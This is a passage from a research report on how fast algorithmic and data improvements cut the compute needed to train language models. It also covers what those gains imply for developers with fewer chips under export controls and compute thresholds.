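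Some evidence points to slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, a limit fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. If the compute needed for a given score had been falling tenfold a year on these tests, newer models should have exceeded the earlier limit, but they did so consistently only in mathematics.

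Prices also suggest a lower figure. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This is only indirect support, because it measures the cost of running models, not training them. Still, about threefold a year has the broadest support. Tenfold is plausible for matching an ability that earlier models already had, but the calculations behind it are less stable.

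### Whitfill's objection

The equation in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. This is false, and Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that it could badly distort the result. Developers know something about the quality of their own methods when they decide how much data and compute to use, so that quality is probably correlated with the amounts they choose.

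The estimated rate of progress can be wrong in either direction if the amount of data developers use depends on how good their methods are. A developer with unusually good methods might beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and stop there. Because its small training run does as well as a rival's large one, the fitted equation underestimates the value of data, attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, and so overestimates the rate of progress. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes the methods' gains to the data and underestimates the rate of progress.

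Whitfill generated artificial datasets with a true rate of 45% a year to see how large the error could be. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

The suggestion that the 2024 study's growth rate could be nine times too high comes from comparing its data exponent β, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 found in controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so a β nine times too small makes growth look nine times too fast. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the yearly gain would be 1.12-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Whitfill calls this a "first-pass" argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

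*A Rosetta Stone* allows a rough check. Comparing models within one generation of Llama avoids the problem, because one developer trained them all with the same methods. When the calculation instead fits compute and release date together across all developers, the implied k falls from 0.168 to about 0.12, and the estimate of progress rises from sixfold to 20-fold a year. This is the error Whitfill describes, and it exaggerates progress. But it raises the number of halvings a year only from 2.6 to 4.3, a factor of 1.7, far less than nine. The check covers only three generations of one company's models, so it can't rule out a larger error.

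### How much of the difference between models is compute?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that developers are equally good. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to training compute, release period and developer. They left out reasoning models, which use much of their compute when answering.

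Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and the identity of the developer explained 14%. The three factors in the equation together left almost half unexplained. The estimates imply that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

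The improvement shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first and last of the three release periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is about 3.4-fold a year, close to the estimate from METR's task lengths. But all of the gain had appeared by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024. Among the ten major developers alone, the coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2-fold, and the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no gain.

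For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, and they conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without superior access to it. The evidence for the exact share is weak. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, which by their figures used about 5,000 times the compute. OpenAI had already released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so the comparison overstates how fast the frontier moved. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate. If it is too high, the method will attribute too much to compute and make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, and the model does look surprisingly inefficient in their results. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute remained the main driver of frontier progress.

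Efficiency matters much more below the frontier. The smallest training run by a major developer that reached 15% on the test, after correcting for guessing, shrank 50-fold over the period, or almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. A developer with few chips can therefore reproduce modest abilities with very little compute, even if it can't train one of the best models.

### From a yearly rate to a delay

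A yearly rate of progress can be turned into a delay. Suppose that a leader has just reached some ability, and another developer has k times less compute. (This k is unrelated to the one in the capability equation.) If efficiency rises g-fold a year, the compute needed for that ability after t years is the original amount divided by g^t. The second developer has enough when g^t = k, which gives

years to reach a fixed ability = ln k / ln g

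If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a developer with a tenth of the compute needed today could reach that ability in ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, years, assuming its own compute doesn't grow.

Meanwhile, the leader moves on. Suppose that both developers' compute grows h-fold a year, so that the gap between them stays at k. The effective compute of each then grows g × h-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's old level once this growth has made up for the factor of k, so

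years behind a moving leader = ln k / ln(g × h)

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports about fivefold. With k = 10, g = 3 and h = 4, the lag is ln 10 / ln 12, or 0.9 years. The table shows both delays for a developer with a tenth of the compute, with h = 4.

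| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years to reach a fixed ability | Years behind a moving leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12-fold (the 2024 estimate, with growth nine times slower) | 20 | 1.5 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For a developer with a hundredth of the compute, all these delays double.

The disagreement over g matters a great deal for estimates of the time to reach a fixed ability, and so for compute thresholds. It matters much less for the lag behind a moving leader, which stays between about 5 and 18 months across the table, because much of the catching up comes from growth in compute. The follower still never closes the gap, because it always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, however fast methods improve.

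The short lags depend on the follower's compute growing as fast as the leader's. If export controls froze it completely, the gap would widen every year. After t years the lag would be

(ln k + t × ln h) / ln(g × h)

With the same numbers, each year that a developer's compute stays frozen puts it almost seven months further behind. A developer that starts 0.9 years behind would be 3.7 years behind after five years.

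All three formulas also assume both sides use the same methods. If the follower instead gets each improvement six months late, its lag behind the moving leader rises from 0.9 to 1.1 years. If its methods are three times as efficient as the leader's, the lag falls to about half a year. The differences Mertens and colleagues found between developers are large enough to outweigh a tenfold gap in compute, in either direction.

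Even if both developers share methods, a single g won't fit them both if those methods work better in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that past algorithmic progress has mostly been of this kind. In the paper's extreme example, ability can't rise above a ceiling proportional to the square of training compute, however good the algorithms are. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have a hundredth of the leader's ceiling, and could never reach a target above its own ceiling by waiting for better algorithms. The paper also suggests that a lasting shortage of compute might lead developers to look for algorithms that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

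## Experiments on algorithms: do efficiency gains reach developers with little compute?

The delays calculated above assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute for every developer. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption in their capability scale, and left separate measurements of progress at small and large amounts of compute to future work.

Experiments can test this assumption directly. Researchers train models of several sizes with and without an improvement and see whether the compute saving grows with size.

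### Small changes overlap

Gundlach and colleagues published the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in November 2025 and have since revised its numbers. To find the individual improvements behind the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, they started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, a design from 2017, underlies almost all current language models and lets each token draw directly on every earlier token in a passage. The researchers replaced one component at a time with an older version, retrained the model and compared how much compute each resulting model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

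| Change | What the component does | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
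| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how large the adjustments are at each stage | Under 1.05-fold |

No single change doubled efficiency, and together the changes gave less than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with the old normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 3.55-fold improvement from the retro version to the modern one, but they measured 1.33-fold. From the older LSTM networks to the modern Transformer, multiplying gives 21.7-fold, but they measured 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Testing changes one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

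The size of the overlap is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. Either way, the total gain at this scale is far below 22,000-fold. Even after adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens, Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain of only 76-fold.

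### The Transformer's advantage grows with compute

LSTMs were a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, tuned each family separately, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. With C for training compute, the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 was proportional to

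1/C^0.093 for modern Transformers, and 1/C^0.067 for LSTMs

To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the two, grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold advantage at a loss of 5.3 and a 29-fold advantage at a loss of 4.4. They extended the curves to the amounts of compute in use in 2017 and estimated a 77-fold advantage.

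The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the changes since 2017 look about equally useful at every scale. If the small difference in exponents is real, the combined gain from those changes would double between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP, but the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows much more.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other improvement that depends on scale, the switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens. The earlier advice to spend most extra compute on larger models did little harm in small runs but more in large ones. They calculate that correcting it raised efficiency 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. This assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models. The estimate also uses the original Chinchilla constants, and with the corrected ones the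 gain would be about 2.4-fold.

Their full reconstruction for 2012 to 2023 multiplies three factors:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculate each one's share from its logarithm. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain and the Chinchilla balance for 16%, so these two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. Using the corrected Chinchilla constants would shift credit from the Chinchilla balance to the Transformer without changing that total, because Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Transformer's 352-fold gain by dividing the retro Transformer's full advantage by the Chinchilla gain. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, they estimate that all algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law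 would bring over ten years.

The large numbers rest on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips, and their largest Transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule. The 3,360-fold figure, which was 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper, applies to runs about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total falls to 485-fold or rises to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain throughout this range, so the 88% figure is more reliable than the total. But Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objects that the relationship between gains and scale might itself change with scale, and no experiment between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP rules that out.

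Tuning is another weakness. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and few have made a similar effort for LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or change its slope.

The 2017 translation results allow a check without extrapolation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares the compute that different systems used. The basic Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, while the best older single system for English to French used 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. A larger Transformer performed about as well as a combination of older systems that used 52 times its compute. These ratios are lower than the 77-fold estimate but well above the 7.9-fold gain in tiny models. There is therefore decent evidence that the advantage grows up to about 10^19 FLOP, but an advantage in the thousands is still a guess.

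### Why the baseline matters

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, a yearly rate of progress means little without a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design, each with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs trained to the same performance, the series becomes 63% more efficient every year, because its advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. Compared with ordinary dense Transformers, it is always twice as efficient, so yearly progress is zero.

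Air travel works in a similar way. A plane saves little time over a car on a 200-kilometre trip but a lot on a 2,000-kilometre one. Someone whose trips get longer each year will save more and more time by flying instead of driving, even if planes never improve.

This matters for the statistics on released models, because developers increased their compute roughly fourfold a year over the period researchers measured. Part of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from the Transformer's benefit growing with compute rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. If compute stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too.

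The twofold figure for mixture-of-experts designs is probably too simple. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. If so, the imagined series would also show some progress against dense Transformers, and the share of past progress that depends on scale would be higher than 88%. The point about baselines still holds because it applies to any improvement with a constant gain.

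The choice of baseline also changes how large a shortage of chips appears. If two developers use modern Transformers and one has a tenth of the other's compute, the gap between the same two models is tenfold when measured in Transformer compute and about 24-fold when measured in the compute LSTMs would need to match them.

### Gains that survive in small models

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether language models would keep improving if developers could get no more compute. They distinguish compute-dependent improvements, which need scale to be effective, from compute-independent ones, which help about equally at low and high compute. Based on published results, they classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and two ways of simplifying attention (the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another) as compute-dependent. The largest gains they estimated all came from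 this group, while the compute-independent changes each gave a gain of 1.7-fold or less.

They then tested several changes on nanoGPT, a simple public program for training a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They used two model sizes and trained every version for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the changed model needed to reach the same loss, so a value below 1 means the change wasted compute.

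| Change | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three are the compute-independent changes, and they helped in both models. But their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with calling them compute-independent. The headline figure of up to 3.5-fold comes from the smaller model. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model also had fewer tokens per parameter, because both models trained for the same number of steps, so short training might explain part of the fall. A full run of the larger model takes about 600,000 steps.

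The bottom two rows fit the idea of compute-dependent improvements, since both changes harmed the small model and did almost no harm to the larger one. But the larger-model figures look too low. Both changes reached a lower loss than the baseline within the 50,000 steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1. Correcting them would strengthen the case that both changes improve with scale. Even so, no compute-dependent change produced a large benefit in the experiment, which did not test mixture-of-experts designs.

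FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation so that a chip spends less time moving data, but it does not reduce the arithmetic. The table counts operations, so it shows almost no gain, yet FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time by about a third, from 484 minutes to 320. That saving matters to a developer with too few chips, who is limited by time on those chips.

### Gains that shrink as models grow

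Some algorithmic improvements speed up small training runs more than large ones. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) compared ten optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard choice. After careful tuning of every optimiser, the best newer ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

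Tuning the training settings can produce or remove an efficiency gain. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes two earlier studies. In one, a newer optimiser, Muon, was up to twice as efficient as AdamW. In the other, such gains could disappear when researchers adjusted the training settings incorrectly for larger models. A comparison at one model size, with one set of settings, is therefore weak evidence of what a developer training a model of another size would gain.

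The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a rate of progress with model size held fixed. Participants try to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that efficiency at this scale rose about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The contest only began in 2024, but Gundlach gets the yearly rate by treating its total gain of roughly 30-fold as progress since GPT-2. Gains were slightly larger in smaller models, and the contest's founder expects that some of the tricks won't work in larger models.

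Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, found slower progress. They retrained models using published recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with at most 10^19 FLOP each. On a set of fairly easy tests, switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase in compute, or 1.24-fold a year. Better data brought a larger gain. Patel and Han suspect that small experiments miss much of the value of newer recipes, because a lot of research went into stopping large runs from breaking down. Such an improvement may save no compute in a small run but make a large one possible.

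Using the formula for reaching a fixed ability, a developer with a tenth of the necessary compute would have to wait 4.9 years if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year and almost 11 years if it improves 1.24-fold, compared with 2.1 years at the threefold rate. The two longer waits assume that the developer relies only on better training algorithms of the kind that work in small models.

Mertens and colleagues found that, among released models, every major developer got more from each unit of compute than small developers did. Companies making smaller models also tended to be more efficient, but not to a statistically significant degree. Small models take less compute to refine through repeated trials, which may offset part of the advantage that some algorithms have at scale.

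### What a developer with fewer chips misses

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large computing budgets, and that limits on chips could slow progress in algorithms too. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restrictions on hardware can't stop models from improving, although they agree that the largest gains need compute. These conclusions are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues compare large developers with small ones, which is the comparison that matters for export controls, while Sanderson and colleagues compare a developer with its own past, which matters more for a compute threshold.

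The fitted curves show how one invention can support both conclusions. Suppose a leading developer has trained an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP when the Transformer appears. A 2017-style Transformer could match that LSTM with about 200 times less compute, so a rival with a hundredth of the leader's chips could now reach the leader's old level. But the leader can also spend 10^22 FLOP on a Transformer and move ahead again, to a level that an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match.

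How much a developer misses also depends on how small its runs are. The 20-fold gain is for a run of 10^16 FLOP, and the 3,360-fold gain is for one of 10^22. Companies affected by export controls use far more than 10^16 FLOP. Even the small open model EngGPT2 took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and Beam took 3.3 × 10^24. At that scale, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute still gets most of the benefit of the Transformer. "Little compute" in these experiments means the scale of a student project, so the results can't show that a company with tens of thousands of chips loses most algorithmic progress.

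A shortage of chips may make it harder to discover new algorithms than to adopt existing ones. A researcher who tested sparse attention only in Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model would have discarded it. Forethought argues that large experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice, since even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. Developers with few chips can copy methods that others publish, but not those that companies keep secret. Large companies can also test more ideas at small scale, so they may find more of the compute-independent improvements too.

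Algorithmic progress may depend less on scale than past experience suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that developers' compute was growing, so they looked for methods that suited growth. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed supply. The experiments also concentrate on changes that leading developers adopted, which favours improvements that work in large models. Nobody has measured how large the gains from research aimed at small training runs would be.

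The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, which now takes a large share of training compute and has driven much recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably yields larger gains at larger scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can strengthen what worked, and small models tend to stop improving at a lower level. The evidence is only suggestive. Nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, and this would be hard to measure because the gain also depends on the data and the earlier pretraining.

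## Experiments on data: can more, better or repeated data replace compute?

A developer short of chips can also try to compensate with data. It can train the model on new text, repeat text the model has already seen, or select or rewrite text so that the model learns more from each token. Only selecting or rewriting text clearly lowers the compute needed to train a model to a given ability.

The Chinchilla law showed that more text of the same quality doesn't save training compute for a developer that already balances model size and data well. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that a developer short of English text could double its effective number of tokens by mixing in Python code, even when the model is tested on ordinary language. But training on a token of code takes as much compute as training on a token of English.

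Large developers are the most likely to run out of new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Most research on scarce data is therefore about using spare compute to get more from limited text, whereas a developer denied chips needs to use data to make up for limited compute.

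### Repeating text saves data, not compute

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, varying how often each one read the same text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Both took the same compute. They described the fading value of repetition with the formula

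effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes' worth of new text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16.

Getting the most from a small dataset takes a lot of compute. With 100 million distinct tokens, the best results required 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes over the data as compute-optimal training with a single pass, and about 7,000 times the compute.

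The formula also leaves out the harm that repetition can do. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes and found that loss can rise as a model memorises its text. The simplest version of their law treats each repeat as new text and then adds a penalty:

extra loss = P × R × N/U

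Here N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size or halving the distinct text doubles the penalty. In a test with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven passes as the best choice, while the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The new law's choice led to better predictions and better scores on other tasks.

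Changes to training can reduce the memorising. The most important change in these experiments is weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that making it ten times stronger than usual cut the penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a task in which the model predicts text after some of its input has been hidden at random. They estimate that this had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

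Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They used 200 million tokens and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The best weight decay was up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. The table shows how much text the standard method would need to match each result.

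| Method | Text the standard method would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.09 times as much | Trained model |
| Single models of unlimited size | 2.29 times | Extrapolation |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Trained models |
| Unlimited numbers of models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | Extrapolation |

The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens. In a separate experiment on mathematics, an ensemble of eight models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, beat a single model trained further on 73 billion. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold saving, but the comparison exaggerates what repetition and ensembling saved, because the single model used the original training settings. With 4 billion tokens, improved settings alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the ensemble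 eventually reached 40.6%.

These methods use a lot of compute. If each of the five models in the table made 16 passes, as the researchers' rule of thumb suggests, training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. By the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute could train one model with 1.1 billion parameters on 21 billion new tokens, about 100 times as much text as the five models used. A developer with few chips and plenty of text would choose the single model.

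qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public project, went further in substituting compute for data. It reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This substitution helps companies that have more chips than good text, and developers working in small languages or specialised fields.

Even for them, the benefit may shrink as models grow. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted a law to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters in which the limit on repetition depends on model size. At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, the paper's constants imply that repeating text endlessly is worth at most as much as having 15 times as much distinct text for a model with 30 million parameters, 5 times for 600 million and 2.5 times for 7 billion.

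The figure for 7 billion parameters is an extrapolation and may be too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same text four times, the law predicts a loss about 2% higher than with new text, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured an increase of 0.5%. This is only a rough check because the two studies used different text.

### Choosing better text does save compute

Most web text is advertising, lists, fragments or duplicates, so developers usually train on a small selected part of it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, measured how much compute such selection can save. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to questions from ten standard tests and kept the top 10%. They compared this method with others by training over 500 models with up to about 10^22 FLOP. Training on unfiltered text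 took 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same average score, and training on text chosen by good existing filters took 1.8 to 2.8 times as much.

The saving over unfiltered text depended heavily on the test. It was 10.4-fold on easy science questions but only 1.8-fold on working out what pronouns refer to. On 39 tests that had not guided the data selection, the models did worse than models trained on text chosen by an ordinary filter. Some of the apparent saving therefore comes from teaching a narrower set of skills.

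Filtering may help developers with small training runs more than those with large ones. In the Apple study, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 FLOP, while the extrapolated optimum at 10^23 FLOP was 30%. A larger model can learn from text that would waste a small model's training. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested a different kind of filter and found no clear trend with compute after allowing for random variation, so the pattern may not hold for every filter.

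At very large scale, filtering data may stop helping. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the whole sample after enough passes through the data.

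The compute needed for this reversal rises steeply with the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would beat text passed through a standard filter only at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. The estimate is based on samples of no more than 10 billion tokens, but it leaves a very wide range in which filtering still saves compute. This saving probably favours developers with fewer chips, unlike the Transformer's advantage, which grows with compute.

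### How much past progress came from data?

Studies of released models usually count better data as part of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han, whose experiments on training recipes are described above, separated the effect of data from that of the recipes by combining those recipes with a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They adjusted model size to suit each compute budget. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they compared scores on ten tests, mostly multiple choice.

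At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, or 1.51-fold a year. The gain from newer recipes was 3.7-fold.

The newer collections' larger size can't explain much of this. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, has about 9 billion tokens, and a compute-optimal run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion. Its text comes from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, the 2025 collection, draws on a far larger part of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model. But newer collections were not always better. The Pile, which added patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than OpenWebText on these tests.

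Patel and Han also trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and collection, at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They could explain 88% of the variation in scores by giving each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points and adding the two. They conclude that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent, so a developer doesn't need a new recipe to benefit from new data.

Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap substantially. If the 12.0-fold gain from newer text and the 3.7-fold gain from the newer recipe were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold over six years, or 1.87-fold a year. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the same period. Part of the gap may be because the calculations compare models at different score levels. Still, a developer that already has the 2025 text should not expect the 2025 recipe to reduce compute by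 another 3.7-fold.

One AI researcher had argued earlier, from experience and without detailed measurements, that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, and the researcher attributes most of this improvement to training text that closely matches the skills people test. On this view, newer models may know less than older ones about things nobody measures, such as obscure forum posts.

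Patel and Han's results support the claim for small pretraining runs, but the comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 is weak evidence by itself because Qwen3 was also trained on much more text, which takes more compute. Even on this argument, reinforcement learning was a real algorithmic advance, although it relies on suitable tasks.

The 12-fold figure may not carry over to leading models. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, and they didn't test reinforcement learning or synthetic text. Their combined rate is also about half the threefold yearly gain estimated from released models.

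### What good public text is worth to a developer with few chips

Anyone can download the best public collections, so a developer under export controls can get much of the 12-fold gain without repeating the work behind it. This weakens compute thresholds, but it does less to close the gap between countries, since developers with more chips can download the same text. Owners of private data, however, can keep them from rivals.

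Selecting better text also leaves less text to train on. The best 10% of Nemotron-CC, a large public collection, comes to 630 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a training run of about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in one pass, or 1.9 × 10^24 in four. DCLM-Baseline, which is less selective and has 3.8 trillion tokens, would support 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in one pass, slightly more than Reflection used to pretrain Beam.

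A compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 41 trillion tokens. The largest developers therefore have to use lower-quality text, repeat good text or generate more of it before smaller developers do. This gives developers with few chips a modest relative advantage, but they lose it if they train a small model on trillions of extra tokens to make it cheap to run.

Filtering can't improve a fixed collection forever either. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past improvements mostly brought training data closer to the best that human experts produce. Once data reach that level, someone has to create better material instead of finding it.

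### Synthetic text costs compute to make

Developers increasingly use language models to write training text, often by rewriting web pages as encyclopedia articles, questions and answers, or lessons. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, found that with large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and textbook-style text alone gave much worse results in many subjects.

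*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters reached the same average score on 14 tests up to 7.7 times faster with the paper's synthetic dataset than with an open web dataset. It was 2.7 times faster than with another synthetic dataset. The study comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and a close match between its data and the tests could explain some of the gain.

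Other experiments suggest that rewriting helps large models much less. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase each document up to 16 times. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted law implies that unlimited paraphrases would be worth at most 70% more original text for a 600-million-parameter model, and only about 3% more for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 3% figure is again an extrapolation, and the results with 8-billion-parameter models are more direct evidence that rewriting can still help at that size. The two sets of experiments may also measure different things, since many paraphrases of one page add few new facts, while turning a messy page into a clear lesson can make its facts easier to learn.

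Qin and colleagues don't count the compute used to write the paraphrases. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, so the cost of writing it, relative to one training pass over it, is

parameters of the writing model / (3 × parameters of the trained model)

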